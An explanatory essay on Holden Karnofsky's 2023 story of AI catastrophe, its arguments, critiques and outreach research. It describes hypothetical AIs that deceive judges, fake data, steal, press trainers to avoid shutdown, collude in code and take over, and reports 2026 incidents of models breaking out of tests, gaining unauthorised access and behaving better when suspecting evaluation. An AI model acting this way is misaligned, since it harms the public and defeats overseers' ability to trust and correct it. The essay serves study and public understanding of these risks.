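# Holden Karnofsky's use of concrete stories to explain AI catastrophe to general readers

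## Who was Karnofsky writing for, and what does his story take for granted?

Holden Karnofsky is a philanthropist and AI safety researcher who argues that advanced AI could end human control of the world. On 13 January 2023 he published *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* on his blog, Cold Takes. The post tells a concrete story, a hypothetical sequence of specific events that shows how a general danger could play out. In it, companies with decent intentions deploy unsafe AI systems across the economy, and AI ends up running the world. Karnofsky does not offer the story as a forecast or expect it to come true in detail. It relies heavily on his earlier posts, which made most of the supporting arguments.

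Karnofsky came to AI from charity. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save lives most cheaply, and later he co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, pandemics, global health and farm animal welfare. According to *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he began as a sceptic about AI risk and made it the focus of his work over some 14 years. He sat on the board of OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. After Open Philanthropy, he worked at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he wrote about voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* profile. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. There he works on one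 such commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling risk from powerful models. He led the development of its third version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, though his own post on it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives his views and not the company's.

He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was when he wrote the story. He has been open about this, and raised it himself in the interview with Wiblin and Harris before making a case for careful AI companies. The marriage matters here because commercial competition between AI developers drives the plot, and his wife helped run one of those developers. It is not obvious how this interest might have biased the story. A story about reckless companies makes the industry look bad, but it may make a company that sells itself as careful look better.

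### The reader who finds it comical

Karnofsky described his intended reader in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a June 2022 Cold Takes post. Many people, he wrote, accept that AI could be dangerous but assume that the danger lies in human misuse, and they find the idea of AI itself going to war with humans "comical and wild". He wanted to make that idea feel serious, and he aimed to write for laypeople without the field's usual abstractions. For his first series on the subject, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he recruited ten "beta readers" and thanked them for telling him what did and didn't make sense. He conceded there that his thesis had a "wacky, sci-fi feel".

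The thesis concerns transformative AI, which means AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, chiefly by automating science and technology. Karnofsky argues from economic history. For most of history, more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This feedback loop broke a couple of centuries ago because richer societies stopped turning extra wealth into extra people. AI that can do research would restore the loop, with computers in place of people, and growth could then become explosive. He put the chance of such AI this century at better than even, and the chance of getting it within about 15 years at more than 10%.

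Much of the story's force depends on the assumption that AI will develop too quickly for society to adapt. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he sympathises with people who would rather deal with problems as they arise, and that he might work on something else if he thought society would have time to adapt to AI. Someone who expects a slow transition therefore has a reason to set the story aside before reading it.

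The story belongs to the second series, which is about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Karnofsky's guide to the AI posts on Cold Takes compares building advanced AI to introducing a new species that can invent weapons, persuade people and copy itself. The posts discuss why an AI would have aims of its own, whether a population of such AIs could defeat humans, and how sensible people would let things get that far. The 2023 story takes up only the last question.

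### Training that rewards looking good

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* Karnofsky starts from how developers build AI today, which he calls trial-and-error training. A developer gives the system a task. The system tries something, more or less at random at first, receives a signal about how well it did, and adjusts so that behaviour with good results becomes more likely. After a huge number of rounds the system is good at the task, but nobody knows much about how it does it. For a fuzzy task such as "produce helpful scientific insights", human judges supply much of the signal.

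His argument that this could reward deception has three steps.

1. The judges make mistakes. Karnofsky uses himself as the example. Suppose he had written a blog post arguing that relations between the sexes were bad before agriculture, and suppose the post was wrong. An AI in training tells him so, with good evidence. He gets defensive and marks the answer down.
2. The training signal therefore tracks what looks good to the judge. Where the judge is right, a true answer and a pleasing answer earn the same mark. Where he is wrong, the pleasing answer earns more.
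3. So the system learns to look good. Over many rounds, a rule like "answer honestly" scores slightly worse than a rule like "work out what the judge will believe, and say that". A system capable enough to follow the second rule will drift towards it.

Karnofsky argues that if a panel checked the judge's work, perhaps by reviewing every hundredth answer, the panel would become the judge, and the system would be rewarded for whatever convinced the panel. Employers have a similar problem. They mean to reward work that helps the company, but they can only reward work that seems to help, and a clever enough employee will notice the difference. Karnofsky also cites a real case in which researchers were training a robot to grasp objects, and it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping.

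Karnofsky doubts that telling the truth is the simpler rule for a system to learn, so a system may not settle for it even if it works nearly as well. On open questions full of value judgments, "what the human would want if they understood everything" may be harder to learn than "what the human rewards".

The remaining step is from deceiving a judge to seizing power. Karnofsky deliberately uses "aim" in a minimal sense that doesn't require desires. A chess program aims at checkmate because it picks the moves that lead there. In the same sense, an AI with some large, unintended aim would have reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, since both help with almost any aim. He calls his arguments for this step reasonably convincing but weaker than the rest of the post.

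A commenter on the copy of *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, raised a related objection. The commenter wrote that mistakes by judges are not enough, because the argument also needs the assumption that training tends towards dangerous, goal-directed behaviour in the first place, which Karnofsky never states. If that tendency were so strong, the commenter argued, developers should run into cruder forms of gaming the score long before they met subtle deception, and might already find those impossible to overcome. The objection seems fair. The three steps show that training leaves room for deception and gives some incentive for it, but they don't show how often a real system would deceive, which is an empirical question.

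### Enough copies would do

Karnofsky's 2022 post deals only with whether AIs could win a conflict with humans. He asks the reader to assume that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs with human-like skills that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considers what would happen.

The standard explanation, which Karnofsky associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, relies on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than any human and able to out-plan, out-hack and out-invent everybody. Karnofsky doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it puts off readers who doubt that extra intelligence would give an AI that much power. His own version assumes only that AI can do roughly what a skilled remote worker can. The danger comes from how easily software can be copied.

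The arithmetic rests on a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who used the brain and other biological benchmarks to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train, and needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

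Karnofsky notes that this many copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at 5 billion. From that starting point, the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research how to run more copies per machine, until there were billions of them.

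The figure is a ratio of two very uncertain numbers, so a tenfold error in either changes it tenfold. Karnofsky assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate and changing nothing else would lower the count to about 30 million, under 1% of the working-age population. But he points out that adopting all the report's central assumptions together would raise the total, because they imply a later and much larger training run. He also treats the whole calculation as a simplification, since transformative AI need not arrive as one system from one giant run.

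Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that by October 2025 OpenAI already had the hardware to run tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. Their calculation differs from Karnofsky's because it covers one company's capacity for running models, and Epoch AI, which published the piece, calls it speculative and back-of-the-envelope. Still, the estimate is within a factor of ten or so of Karnofsky's figure, eleven years before his assumed date. On this evidence, the number of copies is the less doubtful half of his argument.

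Three hundred million AI copies could act as an army only if they shared a purpose, so Karnofsky assumes from the start that they coordinate. He says little about how they would do this, beyond a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. He relies on the same assumption to answer the hope that rival AIs would hold each other in check. If the AIs side with one another against humans, he argues, a balance of power among companies or governments is no protection. A reader who doubts that AIs would coordinate can therefore accept every number in the post without being alarmed.

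Karnofsky answers two common objections. The first is that people could unplug the servers. He agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects them to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run. They might persuade, pay or threaten people to rent property and machines for them. They might also exploit security holes in a company's own servers, so that the machines seem to be doing the company's work while doing something else. Once the AIs had established such a base, attacking it might not be worth the losses, as is true of many small countries. Keeping the number of AIs low might not work either, because if spare computing power is for sale everywhere, a single escaped system could rent some and multiply.

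The second objection is that software has no body. Karnofsky responds by asking readers to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, as large as ours and growing fast, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks most people would worry, and that they should worry about disembodied AIs for the same reasons, since both could hire people, make money, and operate robots and weapons from a distance. The comparison illustrates capability well, but it assumes hostility, as does the post's opening premise.

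In the version Karnofsky thinks most likely, the AIs don't need to escape, because people spread them through companies, factories and armies for profit. He points to *What failure looks like* (2019) for this picture, and acknowledges the influence of its author, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano rejected the stock image of a malicious machine that catches its makers off guard, and described two other ways to fail. In one, which he called "going out with a whimper", AI gets ever better at hitting measurable targets such as profit or reported crime, while people become less able to get what they actually care about. In the other, a "bang", training produces systems that seek influence and stay useful and innocuous until a shock, perhaps a war or a cyberattack, leads many of them to fail at once. Karnofsky's story draws more on the second, although both have an ordinary commercial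 setting.

### A world much like today's

The remaining assumption is that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to the present one. Karnofsky calls answering strategic questions on this assumption "nearcasting". He adapted the word from "nowcasting", as when pollsters estimate who would win an election held today, which is easier than predicting the result on the actual date. The AI companies, customers and training methods in the story are therefore recognisably those of the early 2020s.

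Karnofsky claims three benefits for nearcasting, though he says all three are speculative. A nearcast gives analysts a starting point for asking how a later or stranger world would change the answer. It directs attention to cases where AI comes soon, when the world would have the least time to react and advance thinking would be most useful. Analysts can also repeat the exercise every few years and see how their conclusions change, which provides a kind of feedback in a subject that has very little.

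Karnofsky's scenarios assume that the world still looks normal shortly before transformative AI appears, so the change has to be very abrupt. He expects a fast transition, but not quite that fast, and he names this as a key way in which reality will probably differ from his scenarios.

His larger reservation is that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. Most of the knowledge humanity can be proud of came from observation and experiment, and nearcasting has neither. He expects any nearcast to look "pretty silly" in places with hindsight. He does it anyway, partly because so few people were attempting it and partly because he finds the evidence against futurism weaker than its critics suppose. Past futurists, for example, seldom attached probabilities to their predictions. He thinks the skill lies in separating the robust parts of a scenario from those too specific to rely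 on, just as one can predict that the world will be warmer in a few decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month.

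## How does the story get from customer service software to AI control of the world?

The story starts with customer service chatbots. Karnofsky wrote it in the present tense and marked the point where the hypothetical ends. He called it his "basic default picture" of how things go if people pay little attention to the risks. The story advances without a villain because at each stage somebody has an ordinary reason, usually a commercial one, to take the next step.

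### From rude chatbots to stolen money

A few years before transformative AI, companies sell AI systems for useful but unremarkable jobs. Karnofsky uses customer service as his example, though he doubts that anyone can predict the early products, since they depend on how AI compares with every other way of doing a job. The systems learn from transcripts of successful calls and from customers' satisfaction ratings. He says it would be silly at this stage to think of them as trying to defeat humanity. They have obvious faults, such as giving false information about products, explaining how to do dangerous or illegal things, and insulting people. Some refuse to answer reasonable questions because their developers penalised harmful answers too heavily.

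The companies need a product that customers will buy, so they fix the faults. They set up conditions in which a system is likely to misbehave, penalise it when it does, and reward better behaviour. The faults become rarer, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety. Karnofsky disagrees, because this training improves only the behaviour that people can check. He notes that the story up to this point more or less describes the world of early 2023.

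Then AI becomes good at research, and companies use it to build better AI. A single system helps a research team about as much as a top human scientist would, although people still do important parts of the work. AIs write papers on more efficient algorithms and design faster chips. They could also do most of the work on safety papers, but safety remains a niche with far less money and attention.

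Companies also start to give AIs open-ended goals, such as designing a car that outsells the current ones or finding a profitable trading strategy. The results are mixed, so developers do more trial-and-error training, with AIs helping to score one another's work. Here the story draws on Karnofsky's argument in earlier posts that a system rewarded for impressing human judges has a reason to mislead them.

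The new faults are worse than the old ones. One AI fakes data to show that its algorithm beats the existing one, and engineers use the algorithm for some time before discovering that it is no better. AIs told to make money break into other people's bank accounts. Others form relationships with their human trainers and exploit those relationships to get better ratings, or to persuade the trainers to run more copies of the AIs and not shut them down.

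The companies respond as they did to the rude chatbots. They train the AIs against the bad behaviour, including in simulated situations that might provoke it, and fewer incidents come to light. But in Karnofsky's telling, the AIs have learned not to get caught. An AI that loses reward when humans discover a theft, perhaps long afterwards, has a reason to consider whether they will ever discover it. It stops stealing at every opportunity and steals only when it can get away with it permanently. The most permanent way to escape punishment is to remove the humans who could punish it, so the training might even push AIs towards defeating humanity.

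The whole plot depends on the penalty for a discovered theft teaching an AI to steal more carefully. That is far from certain, since the penalty could also teach it not to steal. Karnofsky gives a reason to fear that the AI would learn to steal more carefully, but he says only that the incentive "might" arise.

### Safer, or more careful?

The story then pauses for a debate between two people, A and B, at a leading AI company. A reports that the research team can build a model ten times as big as the state of the art within weeks. B worries about licensing it to military and financial customers, while A worries that a competitor will get to market first.

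A also points to a chart showing that concerning incidents are falling sharply and that more powerful models cause fewer of them. A argues that if the trend continues, a big enough model should essentially never cause one. B objects that the chart would look the same if the AIs were becoming cleverer and more patient.

Karnofsky explains the problem by comparing AI to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times in a row while many of his rivals failed drug tests. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had been doping all along, with an unusually sophisticated operation to hide it. Either an honest rider or a very good cheat could have had his clean record. Similarly, if incidents fall after a change in training, the developers may have made their AI less deceptive, better at deception, or better at judging when deception would be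 caught. Karnofsky thinks the last could be useful, because if companies audited enough real work, an AI that expected to be caught would behave well most of the time.

Karnofsky's other comparison is to King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him. They show their contempt as soon as they have power over him. An AI might likewise behave perfectly while people can still modify it or switch it off, and differently once they can't. A better investigation could find the past misconduct in the Armstrong problem, but auditing doesn't help with the Lear problem, because there may be nothing to find yet. Nobody can safely test for it either, because a true test would have to give the AI a real chance to take over.

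One way around both problems would be to look inside the AI, which is the purpose of digital neuroscience (interpretability). B has asked the company's lead in this field, whose team spent about a week studying an old theft by an AI and couldn't explain how or why it happened. A replies that the field has always been speculative. B suggests asking the government to regulate every company, and A answers that other countries would catch up. B then asks for better protection against foreign spies and a bigger safety budget, but A refuses both because they would slow the company down.

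The two also disagree about the burden of proof. A asks for evidence that the AIs are dangerous, while B thinks that a company imposing a risk on the whole world should first show that the risk is low. Karnofsky clearly sides with B, but A's position has some merit. If a less careful rival would go ahead anyway, one company's restraint achieves little, and B can't say how anyone would show that the risk is low. B's suspicion is also hard to refute, since good behaviour by the AIs barely counts as evidence against it.

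### Robots and spaceships

Many companies have versions of this debate, and A's side usually wins. Customers want the advantages of AI, and soon AIs manage large companies' finances, help politicians write laws, and develop military strategy. Other AIs build and train many of them.

Digital neuroscience eventually improves, and researchers who examine a randomly chosen AI often find signs that it wants as much power as possible and avoids only behavior that humans could detect. Some people call these readings unreliable, and others point out that humans also like power and think about what they can get away with. The AIs may have bribed a few of the researchers who declare them safe.

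The incidents get stranger. AIs rob a bank with the help of the AIs that run its security, and the two groups seem to have communicated in code. A party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country. Companies build more and more robot-operated factories, and nobody is sure what they are for. Many people now demand a halt to AI development, but others want their own country to stay ahead. It is also too late, because by the time anyone diagnoses an incident, developers have released a much better version of the AI behind it.

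Finally, AIs openly run companies and countries, sometimes through people they have bribed or threatened and sometimes through robots that seize a country's military equipment. They send spaceships across the galaxy with no humans on board. Humanity may die out, perhaps by accident, or live on under AI control. Karnofsky says he doesn't know what the AIs would do with their power. One of his guesses is that they would produce endless digital records of human approval, much as an addict seeks a drug.

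The story still involves science fiction. It avoids a sudden leap to superintelligence, but its AIs can cross the galaxy, which takes technology far beyond anything humans have. The leap therefore still happens, only more gradually and across a whole economy. Karnofsky warns twice that events could move faster than he describes.

The story also becomes less concrete as it goes on. Karnofsky describes the faked algorithm in some detail but gives the takeover only a few sentences, several of which begin with "maybe". The spaceships may put off readers who already find the subject comical, and the plot doesn't need them, since humans lose control well before the first launch.

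### What could go wrong anyway, and what might help

After the story, Karnofsky concedes that misaligned AI may turn out to be "pretty much a non-issue" and that his argument is far from conclusive. Even AI that does what its users want could lead to catastrophe. An authoritarian government might build or steal a leading model and use it to stay in power indefinitely. Companies might sell AI to anyone, and buyers might use it to flood the world with propaganda or to invent weapons that nobody can defend against. Scientists might create digital people whom the law treats as property.

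He lists four things that would help.

- **Alignment research** could produce cheap safety measures, so that B could ask for a few extra tests and not for a halt.
- **Standards and monitoring** would bind every company at once. Karnofsky compares them to the US Clean Air Act, which made reducing pollution part of the cost of doing business.
- **A successful, careful AI project**, months ahead of its rivals, could spend its lead on safety research and share the results. He admits that it is hard to be both careful and in front.
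- **Strong security** would stop a reckless company or state from stealing a careful company's model.

A commenter on LessWrong objected to the idea of a careful project, fearing that every company would call itself the careful one to justify continuing to build more powerful AI. The commenter also asked how a company would know when to pause. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He replied that people who think about the risks constantly should, in theory, be able to decide sensibly when to stop, but that making a pause likely in practice would take a lot of work, including work on safety standards. This is a fairly weak defence of the idea, because it relies on standards to control the companies that were supposed to set an example.

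### The story by late 2026

Another LessWrong reader thought that ordinary engineering would prevent the failures in the story. To stop an AI from faking its results, a developer could have one model propose algorithms and a conventional program test them, so that only real measurements reached the final paper. The reader also argued that developers shouldn't give a trading system hacking skills, because it doesn't need them. Finally, the reader wanted to separate planning from action, so that if an AI planned to make money by robbing someone, the user could reject the plan and ask for a legal one.

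Karnofsky saw some hope in this, but he expected competition to tempt people to skip such checks. It is simpler and quicker to tell an AI what you want, give it a terminal and a web browser, and let it work. Checks are worth the effort while AI is unreliable, but they look more and more like a waste of time as it improves.

The reader replied that people would notice when things went wrong, and asked for an example of a harm that everyone would miss for months. Karnofsky mentioned programmers who cut corners and officials who secretly plot a coup. The reader thought these were very different, because training can easily leave a bug that no judge spotted, but a plot requires foresight and an understanding of one's opponents. The reader didn't expect those abilities to emerge by accident. Karnofsky thought AIs would develop them as people gave AIs more ambitious tasks, where they would be useful.

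Karnofsky was right about access, as general-purpose agents that can use a computer much as a person does are now common. People increasingly use them for long, unsupervised tasks, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, observed in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

A serious AI failure has also now gone unnoticed for months. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from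 Anthropic, reports that the company found a fourth case, dating from January, only in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

These cases are the closest counterpart to the AIs in the story that break into bank accounts. The resemblance is limited because the Claude models were in hacking tests, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic also did more in response than Karnofsky's companies do. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security as well as the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and planned a review by METR, an independent evaluator.

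There is less evidence of faked research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed research sabotage in four leading models. In other tests, AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

A's chart is the closest match between the story and real events. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of an AISI hacking test and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI says no harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then tested several models in 100 similar simulated scenarios (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 attempted such an attack in 60% of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did.

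But the newer models also raised the possibility that the scenario was a test of their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic suggested better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI couldn't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. The fall in attacks therefore fits both A's reading and B's.

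An experiment on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows how researchers might tell the two apart. The model scored 0% on a measure of misbehaviour, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that the score rose to 8% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with suspecting a test. At least some of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on suspecting a test. This is some support for B, but a model can behave better when it suspects a test without having any long-term plan.

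A's claim that more powerful models cause fewer incidents doesn't hold across the industry. Among OpenAI's models, Järviniemi and colleagues found that attempted attacks rose from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra. The 32% figure is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have acted differently if they had seemed real.

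Digital neuroscience is more useful today than it is in A and B's debate, but less useful than it later becomes in the story. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to understand models completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic now uses interpretability methods to investigate real incidents. These methods are also becoming more necessary for monitoring. Researchers learn a lot from the reasoning models write out as they work, but Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

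The later stages of the story have no real-world counterpart so far. Nobody has reported AIs at different organisations secretly cooperating to steal money, a political party under AI control, or factories whose purpose their owners can't explain. No study of randomly chosen ordinary AI models has found that they typically seek power over the world. No AI runs a country, and none has had the chance to take power permanently, so the King Lear problem remains untested.

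## Why tell a story, and does it reach general readers?

Karnofsky writes stories about AI to work out what he thinks and, he hopes, to help other people understand the risk. A story could clarify his own thinking without helping others understand.

### Stories he doesn't believe

Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris in 2023 that he had published four stories about the future of AI, one ending in catastrophe and three ending well. He called the happy ones "excessively specific" and said he didn't believe any of the four. He writes them because specifics help him think. He imagines one course of events, draws general principles from it, and then checks whether he still believes them after putting the story aside. He compared this to doing mathematics by studying one concrete object and asking what its features suggest about the general case.

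Two principles have held up under this treatment. One is that information security is important, because almost every happy story he can think of needs a line saying that no evil person steals the AI and misuses it. The other is that building safe AI isn't enough, because somebody will eventually build a dangerous one and the world needs a way to stop it. The most promising approach he had heard of was to test AIs for danger and have the world act together on the results.

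Two of the happy stories depend on one or two organisations doing an excellent job, such as a careful AI company with a few months' lead. The third is "Success without dignity", Karnofsky's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher so pessimistic that he had written of "death with dignity" as a goal. In this story nobody makes a breakthrough, most things continue on their present path, and humanity avoids catastrophe largely by luck.

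The story starts with companies using trial-and-error training to build AIs of roughly human ability. The AIs either learn to do what people meant, or learn to cooperate because they are too weak to take over. Developers can improve the odds by checking results properly, so that they don't reward an AI for money it got by hacking. The developers then set huge numbers of these AIs to work on safety, and within months the AIs do the equivalent of thousands of years of human research. Some people still build dangerous AIs, but the safe ones outnumber them, much as law-abiding people outnumber criminals. Karnofsky admitted that he partly hates leaving the problem to the AIs, because it is lazy, but he thinks it could work.

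He concluded that if luck might be enough, anything that slightly improves the odds is worth doing, and desperate gambles are not. For example, a company can help by making its model harder to steal, even if theft remains possible. Wiblin was unsure how plausible the story was, and gave some weight to Yudkowsky's view that a bit of extra work here and there would change nothing.

"Success without dignity" and the catastrophe story assume similar training methods but reach opposite endings, largely because the AIs learn different things from human approval. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that nobody knows what AIs would learn from it, but a general reader who encounters only the catastrophe story won't find this out. Another weakness of the method is that Karnofsky wrote all four stories himself. Information security may recur in them because the world needs it, or because he already thought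 it mattered. The theme would be more convincing if it also appeared in stories by people who disagree with him.

### "We'd better build it first"

Karnofsky published *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* on Cold Takes on 25 January 2023, 12 days after the catastrophe story. The post sets out his views on teaching and gives advice to anyone with an audience, from novelists to people who just talk to their friends. He wanted listeners to come away able to hold a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, which is much harder than getting them to agree that "AI safety is important". He thought shouting slogans could backfire, because people might come to find the ideas behind them annoying.

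Karnofsky was especially afraid of convincing people that AI could soon be extremely powerful, but not that building it carelessly could be dangerous. Suppose you want to convince a friend of both. You start with the power, because it's easier to understand and your friend won't care about the danger until they believe in the power. Your friend believes you, then goes to help the right people build powerful AI as fast as possible.

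In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has adopted the competition frame, in which the main concern is who builds powerful AI first. In the caution frame, a race could leave everyone worse off, including the winner. Someone in the competition frame tends to want faster development and a tougher line with rival countries, while someone in the caution frame wants to slow down and cooperate. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen the friend's mistake in several significant cases, but he gave no examples. He worried most about people in national security, because he thinks governments are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries.

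Karnofsky had tried to guard against this in his first series. He chose the phrase "most important century" partly because such a long period would be less exciting to the people he worried about. He also raised the problem of misaligned AI before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive. He accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out. He doesn't claim to have got the balance right.

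A story in which the builders also lose addresses this fear more directly. In the 2023 story, the companies that attract customers lose control along with everyone else. A company has much less reason to want to be first if its own AIs will deceive it.

But a reader could still finish the story thinking in the competition frame. A, the employee who wants to build the bigger model, argues from that frame throughout, and B never finds a good answer to the point that rivals will go ahead anyway. Karnofsky also says that both frames have some merit, and one of his own remedies is a careful company that stays ahead of the others, so a reader might naturally conclude that the careful company should try to win quickly.

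### How much to explain, and what to leave out

Karnofsky also asked communicators to explain how and why an AI could come to have dangerous aims. He thought that without such an explanation, the worry sounds like "lazy anthropomorphism". Even experts often lack this background. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea that self-preservation helps with almost any aim. The people who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so this doesn't show that explanations cause worry. Also, only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

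Some campaigners prefer to start with familiar harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health, and hope that public anger about them leads to regulation that also makes catastrophe less likely. Karnofsky is wary of relying on the risks that are easiest to understand, because people who misunderstand the danger may see those risks shrink and decide that it is safe to develop AI as fast as possible.

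Critics of catastrophe stories worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. The evidence so far is against this. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the US and UK. The University of Zurich reported that participants remained highly concerned about current problems such as discrimination even after reading dramatic warnings about AI threatening humanity.

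Karnofsky notes that films have made the idea of AI turning on its makers familiar, naming HAL 9000, Skynet, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina*. He wonders whether they have made it too familiar, because people tend to balk at anything that feels like science fiction. Yet in the same passage he refers readers to the journalist Matt Yglesias's case for embracing the comparison with *The Terminator*. The comparison instantly illustrates one of Karnofsky's points, that the AI's builders lose too, but it doesn't explain training or commercial pressure, the parts he says are hard to get across.

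These stories may be more convincing without anything exotic. Someone explaining AI risk to a sceptical mother might leave out engineered diseases, boiling oceans and machines that can talk anyone into anything, because she won't believe them even if they are possible. She may also need some experience of being hopelessly outmatched, because a logical argument alone won't make her feel helpless.

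Others object that this gives up too much. Human societies really are vulnerable to engineered diseases, and at least one person who raised the threat with British civil servants in 2023 found that they took it seriously. An AI also doesn't have to persuade everyone. It could bribe some people, frighten or confuse others, and fool a few completely, as human political movements have done. The reply is that the listener then has to accept one strange idea, engineered diseases, before she can accept another, dangerous AI.

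Ordinary mechanisms seem to be the better choice for general readers, at least at the start of a conversation. Most of Karnofsky's plot already uses them, since theft, bribery and faked data need no new science.

Karnofsky's own rule about detail is looser. He recommended real-world examples and simple analogies because readers had consistently told him that concrete writing helps, but he wanted them chosen carefully "so that the key dynamics aren't lost". By that rule, he could cut the spaceships from his own story but would have to keep the AI that learns to steal more carefully.

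### A small test of the story itself

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson tested a shortened version of the 2023 story against three other texts. The test was his project for a course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches people about AI safety. He praises BlueDot's choice of material but doesn't say whether it included the story.

Wilson's other texts were a summary of experts' fears, an explanation of how AIs can take goals too literally, and an analogy about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The analogy comes from a piece by Ajeya Cotra on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, so two of the four texts came from that blog.

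Wilson randomly assigned 100 people in the US to read one text each. Twenty were his friends and relatives, and the other 80 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Afterwards they said how the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI and their support for federal regulation. He scored the answers from −1 for "less" to 3 for "much more", with 0 for "no change".

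| Text | Average time spent (min:sec) | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened story | 4:11 | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Experts' fears | 1:37 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Eight-year-old's company | 3:11 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Literal goals | 3:05 | 1.24 | 1.60 |

The story came first on both questions, but neither result was statistically significant. If all four texts worked equally well, differences at least this large would turn up by chance about 18% of the time for concern and 40% for regulation. Wilson would have needed roughly twice as many readers to have a good chance of detecting a real difference in concern as large as the one he saw.

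Of those who read the story, 84% became at least slightly more concerned, not much above the 72% to 80% for the other texts. The story stood out more in the share of readers who became "much more" concerned, which was 36%, compared with 24% for the next best text.

The design has other problems. No group read something unrelated to AI risk, so we can't tell how people would have answered anyway. Readers judged how their own minds had changed moments after reading, from a list with three ways to answer "more" and only one way to answer "less". The shortened story also left out the spaceships and opened with real incidents, including one in which a Microsoft chatbot threatened a philosophy professor, so even if this text had clearly done best, that wouldn't have shown that the storytelling was responsible.

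Wilson's questions also don't measure understanding, which Karnofsky cared about most. A reader can become much more worried without being able to explain why an AI might learn to hide its thefts. The answers on regulation are a little more informative about the two frames. Of the story's readers, 96% became more supportive of regulation and none became less so, so they don't seem to have rushed into the competition frame. But someone can want AI companies regulated at home and still want their own country to win.

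In a comment on the project, Wilson wrote that he had no plans for a follow-up study. He had gone to work with the AI Safety Awareness Foundation, which runs in-person workshops for people without a technical background. Karnofsky recommended something close to this. He expected more success with people who hear from you often than with those you reach through "some viral blast of memery", though he made an exception for anyone skilled enough to get subtle ideas across that way.

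Other campaigners have tried to reach a much larger audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive that included sponsored social media posts and partnerships with influencers such as the YouTube star Hank Green. An eight-week fellowship supported experienced creators on the condition that 60% of their content during that time dealt with AI's impact on society. Sponsored posts that people see once don't fit Karnofsky's advice, though a creator whose followers watch every week may fit it fairly well.

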